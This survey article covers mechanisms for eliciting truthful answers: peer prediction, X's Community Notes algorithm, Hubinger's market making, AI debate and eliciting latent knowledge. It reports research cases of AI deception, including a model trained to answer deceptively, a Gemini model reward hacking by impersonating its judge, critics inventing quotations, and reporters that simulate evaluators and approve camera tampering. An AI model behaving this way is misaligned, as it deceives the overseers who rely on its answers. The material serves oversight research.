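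Another limit applies even to people who want to be honest. Faltings and colleagues prove that no payment based only on people's answers can make honesty the best strategy for every possible prior belief. To see why, suppose one buyer expected 10% of kettles to leak, saw a leak, and now expects 30%. Another expected 50%, found no leak, and now also expects 30%. They hold the same beliefs about what other buyers will report, so any payment rule offers them the same expected reward for each answer. If the rule makes one answer strictly best, one of the two buyers has to lie to get the higher expected reward. Faltings and colleagues also prove that without some restriction on prior beliefs, no such payment can guarantee that even the overall distribution of reports approaches the true one. Output agreement avoids the problem only because the self-dominating condition excludes the first buyer,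 who saw a leak but still thinks most kettles are sound.

It is unclear how well these mechanisms work with real people. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". Most are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay. A trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people had better results. The researchers rewarded some participants for predicting the forecasts of a group of experts, and these participants were significantly more accurate than people without an incentive. But the researchers had scored the experts against actual outcomes, so predicting the experts' forecasts was nearly the same task as predicting the outcomes. Faltings and colleagues also report that the peer truth serum and a prediction market produced about equally accurate forecasts on a public website.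 Many of the questions on the site, such as who would win the 2014 soccer World Cup, had answers that users could expect to learn, which may have encouraged them to aim for the truth.

### Scoring language models by each other's answers

Researchers use the name peer prediction for schemes that reward an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply one to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable answer *B* is, first without seeing answer *A* and then after reading it. The score of *A* is

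log P(*B* given *A*) − log P(*B*).

If reading *A* raises the expert's probability for *B* from 10% to 30%, *A* scores log 3 = 1.10. The idea is that someone who knows the right answer can often guess where others will go wrong, while a misleading answer makes the others harder to predict.

To test this, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer exam questions deceptively. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy without an answer key, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly worked less well. In further tests, small experts were often better than large ones at separating honest from deceptive answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve the problem itself relies more on the answer it reads, so a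 misleading answer harms its prediction more.

That doesn't explain why the correlation between scores and correctness was sometimes negative with a large expert. In one comparison, it was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

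The score also depends on which models are in the pool. In the training experiment, three of the four models that supplied answers were honest. When Qiu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter expert and made two or three of the four deceptive, the deceptive answers scored higher. Deceptive answers did less well with a much smaller expert, though the results were mixed when three models were deceptive. The score favors true answers because of what honest answers have in common, but models trained on similar text, or repeated answers from one model, can also share misconceptions.

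### Community Notes

Community Notes is a fact-checking program on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for the company's platforms.

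Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the program's original name, explain how X finds such notes. Their model predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, as

*μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*.

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings and *iᵤ* is how lenient the user is. The product *fᵤfₙ* is high if the user's viewpoint matches the note's, and negative if they are opposed. The algorithm estimates these viewpoints from the ratings alone, and they correspond closely to the political left and right. The remainder, *iₙ*, is the note's own helpfulness, and X shows the note if *iₙ* is at least 0.40.

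Suppose 100 people, 80 with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 with a viewpoint of −1, rate two notes. All of the 80 and none of the 20 find the first note helpful, while 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 find the second helpful. Both have 80% support, so a simple vote couldn't distinguish them. If the baseline is 0.4 and everyone is equally lenient, the model fits the first note with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5, because 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the 80 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the 20. The second note has a viewpoint of zero and a helpfulness of 0.4, just enough to appear.

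The algorithm also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoint. It therefore attributes support to viewpoint wherever it can, and the helpfulness score of a note with few ratings stays close to zero. Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter (now X) compared this method with an earlier rule that required 84% of ratings to be favorable. Survey participants who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the earlier rule.

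In the voting example, the model discounts the influence of two newspapers with opposite politics, but not a mistake that readers of both papers make, because their agreement looks the same as agreement on a fact.

### Rewards for siding with the outcome

Community Notes doesn't pay its raters, but since September 2022 new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes in line with the verdicts the algorithm eventually reaches. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues argue in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) that this pushes people to anticipate the consensus, much as output agreement does. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the center. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a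 note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would raters judging notes more on their merits, which is the program's goal. Elon Musk also took over the company in October 2022, so the rule wasn't the only thing that changed. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgments are consistent after the model adjusts for their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their method predicted other ratings better than X's algorithm did, but they didn't test whether it selected more accurate notes.

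### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The notes do seem to be accurate on at least some topics. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines in 2024 and found 97% entirely accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) is less favorable about notes on health, which it checked with a language-model system. The system's judgment of correctness differed from the raters' on 14.0% of the notes they had found helpful, though this isn't an error rate, because the system can also be wrong. Common problems were claims that the cited source didn't support, misread sources and conclusions that went too far. The paper suggests that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigor.

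Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* put the share of notes that become visible at 10.9%. Some of the rest are poor or unnecessary, but the agreement rule also excludes accurate notes on divisive subjects. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation had failed to win enough agreement, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages. A high accuracy rate among published notes is therefore weak evidence of how many false posts get corrected.

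Agreement also takes time. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes took an average of 21.7 hours to reach helpful status after they were written, with a median of 6.2 hours. Research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues found that a note reduces reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% after about 48 hours. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X began testing a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that notes were too slow.

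Published notes can disappear as more ratings arrive, and organized groups can exploit this. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy's drug use. The note was rated helpful after about three hours. The person who had posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and it lost its helpful status about a day later. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this Telegram channel and another.

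### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers and its own team run AI systems that propose notes, while human volunteers still rate them. Miller and colleagues, who run the program, report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the following year. In June 2026, their own system, Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became helpful. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI systems, so many of these might otherwise have had none.

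In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an independent AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher than the human ones, but this advantage shrank toward both political extremes, especially on the right. Raters more often credited the AI notes with neutral language and good sources. Yet only 13% of the AI notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human notes, probably because X gave AI writers access to posts later and the AI notes collected fewer ratings.

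Ratings are now in short supply. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of proposed notes grew by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%. The shortage has also held back collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026. An AI system drafts these and revises them in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revision made the notes more helpful, but they still reached helpful status less often than notes written by humans or AI alone.

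Community Writer deals with the shortage by predicting what raters will like. Its developers trained one of its writing models on what people had found helpful. Another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and a third starts deleting unpromising notes after as few as three ratings. The system therefore optimizes for raters' approval much more strongly than volunteers writing a few notes each ever did. Some parts of the system do check facts, for example by comparing images in a post with screenshots of the cited source. But Miller and colleagues measure its success by ratings, speed and views, none of which would reveal a false note that people on both sides found convincing.

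## A model trained to predict what a person will end up believing

Community Writer predicts whether raters will find a note helpful as it stands. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training a language model to make the harder prediction of what a person will think about a claim after hearing every argument that could still change their mind. Hubinger hoped such a model could help with questions that people can't easily judge alone.

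### The training loop

Training involves a person and two models, a predictor and an arguer. For a yes-or-no claim, each round has two steps:

1. The predictor reads the claim and any arguments so far, and estimates the probability that the person will finally give the claim.
2. The arguer, which can query the predictor, writes the argument that will change this estimate the most, in either direction.

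The rounds continue until the estimate stops changing or the models reach a set limit. The person then reads all the arguments and states a probability, *p\**. If *pₜ* is the predictor's estimate in round *t*, the losses that training tries to reduce are

predictor: −*p\** ln *pₜ* − (1 − *p\**) ln(1 − *pₜ*)

arguer: −|*pₜ₊₁* − *pₜ*|.

The predictor's loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected loss is lowest when it outputs its best prediction of the probability the person will give. The arguer scores highest by moving the estimate as far as possible, whether or not its argument is true.

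Suppose the claim is that Hospital A is safer than Hospital B, and the predictor starts at 50%. The arguer points out that 4.1% of A's patients died, compared with 2.4% of B's, and the estimate falls to 10%. In the second round, the arguer argues for A. Of A's 1,000 patients, 800 were severely ill, compared with 200 of B's 1,000. Among severely ill patients, 5% died at A and 8% at B. Among mildly ill patients, 0.5% died at A and 1% at B. The estimate rises to 85%. In the third round, the arguer notes that A's figure for mildly ill patients is based on a single death, and the estimate falls to 75%. No other argument changes it. The person reads all three arguments and also says 75%.

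| Arguments so far | Predictor's estimate | Predictor's loss | Change from the next argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.69 | 40 points |
| Overall death rates | 10% | 1.75 | 75 points |
| Death rates by severity added | 85% | 0.60 | 10 points |
| Small numbers added | 75% | 0.56 | None |

The arguer opened with the misleading figures because they had the largest immediate effect. Starting with the death rates by severity would have moved the person's estimate by only 35 points, from 50% to 85%. If training had stopped after one round, the person would probably have said 10%.

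The loss compares every estimate with the final 75%, including the one the predictor made before seeing any arguments. After training on many claims, the predictor should therefore learn to predict 75% immediately. Citing the overall death rates would then earn the arguer nothing, because the predictor would already allow for the reply. Developers would discard the arguer and keep the predictor to answer questions. For questions that need more than a yes or no, the predictor would give probabilities for the different final answers the person might write.

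### Why a stable estimate means a settled belief

Hubinger derived the scheme from a prediction market in which a trader can influence the event. Suppose yes contracts cost 40 cents and no contracts cost 60 cents. A trader has $10, too little to move the price, but can take an action that changes the event's probability. If the action raises it to 70%, the trader buys 25 yes contracts, which are now worth $17.50 on average, for a profit of $7.50. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the trader buys 16.7 no contracts worth 90 cents each, for a profit of $5. In general, with a budget *k*, a price *p* and a new probability *q*, the expected profit is

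*k*(*q* − *p*)/*p* if *q* is above *p*, and *k*(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *p*) if it is below.

Either way, the profit grows with the distance between *q* and *p*, so the trader looks for the action that makes the current price as wrong as possible. If the price remains stable while such traders are in the market, they have no profitable action left. Hubinger concluded that a stable price estimates the probability after all possible manipulations, even if nobody has carried them out yet.

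If the event is the person's final verdict on a claim, the manipulations become arguments, and a stable price estimates the belief that no available argument would change. The predictor acts as the market maker and the arguer as the trader. The arguer's loss is a simpler version of the profit formula, with the same slope in both directions.

A real dealer learns from traders who know something about the outcome, but this market is settled by the person's opinion, which no step in the loop compares with the facts. If the arguer had invented the hospitals' death rates and nobody had noticed, both models' losses would have been the same. The predictor is a human simulator by design, although the person it simulates has heard far more arguments than a real evaluator usually would.

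### What would make the settled belief true

For the settled belief to be true, the person has to find true arguments more convincing than false ones after hearing all the rebuttals. Hubinger suggested making this more likely by letting the arguer question and inspect saved copies of itself from earlier rounds. Suppose a lie raises the predictor's estimate from 50% to 90%. If the arguer then exposes the lie, the estimate falls back to 50%, and the arguer gets as much reward for exposing the lie as it did for telling it. The predictor should eventually learn to expect the exposure, and such lies would stop changing its estimate. But this works only for lies that someone can convince the person are false.

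A true argument may also cost too much to defend. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) generalizes Hubinger's scheme to other kinds of decisions. The generalized scheme rewards each piece of information at the end, according to how much it seems to have improved the decision given everything the person has learned since. In one of the paper's examples, a cheap fact would lead someone to the better of two choices, which is worth one unit more than the other. An equally cheap but misleading rebuttal would change the person's mind back, and answering it would cost 100 units. Nobody would pay that, so a model that predicts all this never mentions the first fact, and the person makes the worse choice.

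Hubinger's scheme also requires both models to be myopic, meaning that neither plans beyond its current step. Suppose the arguer has decisive evidence that would raise the estimate from 50% to 90%. A myopic arguer presents it immediately and scores 40 points. An arguer that planned ahead could first use a weak argument to lower the estimate to 30%, for 20 points, and then present the evidence for another 60. That arguer would have a reason to hold back its best evidence for as long as it could keep moving the person's opinion.

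Katja Grace had earlier suggested buying the truth from a liar by paying whenever the liar changed your mind, and Paul Christiano had concluded that it wouldn't work because the liar could sell the information in small pieces. Hubinger regarded the need for myopia as an advantage, because developers would only have to detect whether a model plans several steps ahead at all, which might be easier than working out how far ahead it plans. The predictor has to be myopic too, because its estimates could otherwise influence the opinions it predicts.

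### Objections and replies

A person can stop changing their mind and still be wrong. One commenter on Hubinger's post described a case in which the arguer's first message persuades the person to adopt an extreme view and ignore everything that follows. The arguer gets the largest possible reward, the estimate never moves again, and the loop ends just as it would for a well-founded belief. Hubinger accepted the general point that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, even to someone who had heard every counterargument. He thought the result would probably still be better than that of a debate between two models, which tests only the two most convincing positions, but he didn't believe this very strongly.

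Another commenter asked how the method would handle beliefs that take a very long time to settle. The example was a question as hard as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" would have been for an educated person in 1690, which people still argue about today. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the answer could depend mostly on what the person believed at the start. Hubinger said he had in mind running the loop until the estimate converged, but he couldn't say what the predictor would do with a question that took longer to settle than any in its training.

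In an example from the comments, a person estimates how many of 1,000 coin flips came up heads but can inspect only one coin at a time. Suppose 600 came up heads, and the person counts each unseen coin as half a head. After seeing 20 randomly chosen coins, 12 of them heads, the person's answer is 12 + 490 = 502. That is 98 too low, even though nobody has said anything false.

It isn't clear that training would converge either. If the predictor learned to say 600 at the start, the arguer would earn nothing by revealing coins. The arguer could do better by sometimes withholding them, because the person's final answer would then vary and the predictor couldn't always predict it. Hubinger replied that an arguer that takes into account its own effect on the predictor's training isn't myopic in the sense he meant. The commenter asked how anyone would train an arguer that didn't take this into account.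 Hubinger proposed additional checks on the models' internal reasoning, and called it "pretty unknown" whether they would work.

Long chains of reasoning are another difficulty. Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, one model can state the total and the sums of the two halves, and its opponent can dispute one of the halves. After ten such splits they reach a single number that the person can check. In market making, the person has to work out the answer from the arguments, which takes 1,023 additions. Hubinger suggested letting arguments cite the predictor's answers. If the predictor is already right about both halves, the person needs only one addition.

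But the person would then rely on answers that nobody had checked, and these could support each other in a circle. The arguer might justify 8 − 5 = 2 by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify 2 + 5 = 8 by citing the predictor's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Hubinger believed that people could in theory prevent circles by accepting only arguments that refer to smaller problems. But for most questions outside arithmetic, it is hard to say which problem is smaller.

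### A test without people or training

Holmes built a small version of the loop in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) but did not implement the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a larger test with 16 language models in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025). The same model played both the predictor, which gave a judgment, its reasons and a probability, and the arguer, which then tried to change that probability as much as possible. The loop ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of each other, so it could stop while the estimate was still drifting, for example from 60% to 80%.

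The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a model's first judgment to its last. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with misconceptions, and Scruples contains everyday moral dilemmas.

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
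| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Gho and colleagues give an average of −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but the five individual results average −0.3. Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gained 20.1 points on justice, and the largest Llama model gained 17.0 on TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 3.5 points. Mid-sized models tended to gain the most.

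The experiment tests only a small part of Hubinger's idea. No person took part, so the predictor was forecasting its own later opinion. Gho and colleagues also didn't train either role, so they couldn't observe what happens when an arguer gets better at changing opinions. The comparison was with the model's first answer, so some of the gain may have come simply from giving it up to nine chances to reconsider. For the moral questions, "accuracy" means agreement with human judgments, so this part of the test can't distinguish what people believe from what is true.

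### Debate and the rewards of persuasion

Researchers have tested debate much more thoroughly than market making. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than their judges. Two models argue for opposing answers, a judge picks one, and training rewards the winner. As in market making, the reward depends on somebody's opinion. Proponents of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

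In 2024 experiments, debate helped judges answer more accurately when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues let debaters quote from a text hidden from the judge, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges' accuracy rose by four percentage points when models were trained to win debates, but found no such benefit from training a lone advocate to convince the judge. Another 2024 study found that debate helped much less when judges could see all the relevant information themselves.

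In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had the critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

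None of the models in that experiment were learning to win, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics to win the approval of a weaker Gemini judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them.

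Adding a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected the answer kept the judge reliable for longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training with an answer key, and then stayed near 74.7%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favored longer arguments. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the other model had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed, but allowing the other model to reply made up for much of this weakness.

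In a separate test, a critic earned reward for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, as given by the answer key, whichever side that favored. The same model easily learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the critic improved only slowly at persuading the judge.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also studied self-play against a judge without an answer key, and found the same pattern from simply selecting the best of several answers. The gap between apparent and real accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. A model that is right 95% of the time can mislead its judge about at most 5% of its answers, so persuasion can do the most damage on hard questions.

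Human judges seem to benefit from hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single model argued for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

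Results for AI judges varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some of them to hold mistaken beliefs. In panels of three, reading the same arguments strengthened both correct and mistaken beliefs. Accuracy fell from 10.9% to 3.9% among judges with mistaken beliefs and rose from 91.2% to 97.1% among those with correct beliefs.

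The judges then discussed their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges who were right but in the minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong and in the minority switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. False arguments may have been more persuasive, or the instructions may have made the mistaken judges less likely to switch. In panels of different models the pattern reversed: judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the right one 27.8% of the time.

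Some of the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study also held firm beliefs that were false. Of those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, a quarter had chosen the wrong statement. The judges had read only three short turns from each side, so further arguments might have changed some of their minds.

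## A model trained on human answers to report what it knows

Hubinger's predictor is supposed to learn what a person will believe. People would often rather have the model's own information, because a model can represent facts its evaluators never observe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report such facts when they can't check its answers.

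In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out whichever actions lead to footage that people like. Some actions could produce good footage even though the diamond is gone, for instance by putting a picture of it in front of the lens. The predictor can forecast that footage reliably only if its calculations reflect the trick. Developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently, and hope that it will also be accurate in cases that people can't judge.

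### Two reporters with the same training score

The reporter might be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. Or the reporter might be a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

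Suppose evaluators answer 98% of the training questions correctly, but only 40% of yes-or-no questions about cases with a tampered sensor. They do worse than chance on those cases because the tampering makes the footage look normal. Assume that the predictor is always right about the diamond, that both reporters work perfectly, and that the evaluators' mistakes follow a pattern the simulator can learn.

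| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with evaluators on training questions | 100% | 98% |
| Agrees with them after developers remove all mistaken answers | 100% | 100% |
| Correct on training questions | 98% | 100% |
| Correct on tampered-sensor questions | 40% | 100% |

If developers use the evaluators' answers as they are, the simulator gets the better training score because it copies the evaluators' mistakes. If developers remove every mistake, the two reporters score the same, so the training score doesn't favor either.

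The simulator is accurate wherever evaluators have the relevant information and reason well from it, and more tests on questions that people can answer would only confirm this. Even a test that included some tampering might not raise suspicion. If the simulator is right on 98% of questions without tampering and 40% of questions involving a tampered sensor, its overall accuracy would still be 97.4% on a test where one question in a hundred involved a tampered sensor.

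Tampering becomes more common once the system uses the reporter to choose plans. Suppose it considers 100 plans, of which 5 keep the diamond safe, 75 lose it in plain view, and 20 lose it and tamper with the camera. With the error rates above, the simulator approves about 5 safe plans, 1 or 2 obvious failures, and 12 plans that involve tampering. Nearly two thirds of the approved plans involve tampering, although the reporter was 98% accurate in training.

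### The weather reporter

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this worry as a theorem and prove it. They describe the problem with a causal influence diagram, a network of arrows from causes to effects that includes the model's decision and its reward. In their example, a model reads weather reports with the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each of them. But the developers never observe the sunshine, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

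A truthful answer states what is the case, while an honest answer states what the model considers most probable, given what it observes. Suppose the sun shone on 70% of days with a certain set of measurements. A well-informed model would honestly answer "sunny" for every such day and be wrong about 30% of them. A model can also be honest but wrong because it misunderstands the world, like a soccer referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules their correct calls.

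A model's honest answer is also true when its observations leave only one possible answer and it is capable enough to work that answer out. The proof relies on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about models that perform well even when their environment changes, for example when a wind gauge jams and always reads zero. In almost all environments of a certain kind, such a model must have learned nearly correct probabilities for how the world works. If its expected reward is never more than *δ* below the best possible, its probabilities are off by at most *Cδ*, where *C* is a constant. The true answer has a probability of 1 given the observations, so the model gives it at least 1 − *Cδ*. If *Cδ* is below one half, the model gives every other answer a lower probability, so its honest answer is the true one.

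Developers could encourage honesty by rewarding true answers if they could always tell which answers are true. In practice, they reward answers that match an evaluator's best guess.

### What the theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. Random mistakes do little harm, but if the model can predict some of the mistakes, repeating them increases its reward, so every model that gets the highest possible reward is a simulator.

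The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares two goals a model might have, giving its best guess about the truth and matching the evaluator:

1. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. A fully capable model that always tries to match the evaluator therefore gets the highest possible reward in training.
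3. On questions that the evaluator gets wrong, this model gives the evaluator's wrong answer.
4. If the training method might produce any model with the highest possible reward, it might produce this one.

The theorem shows that a method can't guarantee an honest model if it judges models only by how they behave in training and developers have no other grounds for expecting one top-scoring model over another. It doesn't give a probability of failure, and it would still hold if 999 out of 1,000 training runs produced a translator. It also doesn't cover methods that use a model's internals to prefer translators.

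The theorem relies heavily on the assumption in step 4. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training tends to find some solutions more easily than others, and if someone proved that this tendency always led to translators, the theorem would no longer apply. Nobody has proved that, but the "impossibility" in the title is narrower than it sounds because it depends on this assumption. The theorem may also understate the difficulty of the developers' task, because it assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables. A real predictor might have nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "vault".

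Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem, because a reporter has to give honest answers even when nobody will score them. Training a chatbot on users' approval raises the same problem, with users as the evaluators.

### Attempts to favor the translator

Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would produce a translator in every conceivable case. They tested each method on paper by trying to imagine a case in which it would produce a simulator instead. Such a counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

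One idea is to have a person tamper with the camera on purpose and label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that people could discover, and this person exploits one of them. An observer who considers only three others will miss the tampering, and so will a reporter that simulates this observer. But a reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks all 100. It would get every training question right and still miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows. AI assistants could help people learn more physics, but the predictor might learn some facts in training with far fewer resources than people would need to learn them, even with that help.

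Another idea is to penalize complicated reporters. This might favor a translator, which needs something like a dictionary, over a simulator, which has to contain a model of how people understand the world. But the dictionary might be larger than that model. If the predictor represents everything as atoms, a rule for recognizing a diamond in a vault could be extremely long. The dictionary also grows as the predictor becomes more complex, while the model of human understanding stays the same size.

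Developers could also penalize a reporter for using late steps in the predictor's calculations. A theft happens before the footage that hides it, so a translator should be able to answer earlier than a simulator. This fails if a robber first tampers with the camera so that nobody will notice anything, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond, because what people will believe is settled before the theft is.

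The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, then invited the public to suggest solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, which together earned $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions. The table shows four of the main ideas.

| Proposal | Why it might favor a translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | Footage can look the same whether or not the diamond is there, and only a translator would give different answers | A simulator treats the internal state as a random number and uses it to pick one of several plausible answers |
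| Reward answers that help another AI system with its task | True answers contain useful information | The reporter hides a code in its answers to questions that people are unsure about |
| Penalize sudden changes in the answers between similar cases | If a robber puts up a fake screen faster and faster, a simulator changes its answer once the movement fits between two camera frames | Similar internal states may represent very different facts, like two sentences that differ only by the word "not" |
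| Train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors | Each translator may need only a small update from the one before | The predictor develops a new way of representing the world, and a simulator is easier to add than a second translator |

Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than translating. That may not be true of a given model, so a proposal that fails in theory could still work in practice.

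### Probes on models that give wrong answers

Researchers can test some of these ideas with probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In one of the 12 tasks, models judged whether a sum was correct. When the name was Bob, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

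Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations in prompts with Alice, then applied them to prompts with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes, while one that had found a representation of the truth would still give the right answers. The researchers scored each probe by how often it rated a true example above a false one. They also scored a probe trained to follow Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers, then calculated how much of the gap between those two their own probes had closed.

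The best method closed 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it closed 75%. On the hard questions, the probe that followed Bob scored 0.53 on average and the one trained on correct answers scored 0.87, so closing 75% of the gap means scoring a little under 0.8. Probes in the middle layers carried over to Bob more reliably than probes in the later layers, closer to the output.

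A method that used almost no labels did worse. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation take opposite values. It closed 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, and 15% when the training data also included Bob's questions.

These results show that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the experiment made this fairly likely, because the researchers trained each model on Alice's correct answers as well as Bob's mistakes. A model trained only to give the answers evaluators believe might be less likely to represent the right one.

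### Truth and features that resemble it

Probes trained on one kind of statement sometimes work well on another. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements separate along a direction in a model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared their probes with a classifier that used only the wording of each statement. After training on statements comparing two numbers by size, the probes correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations, while the wording classifier got 49% right. The probes must therefore have found more than a pattern in the wording.

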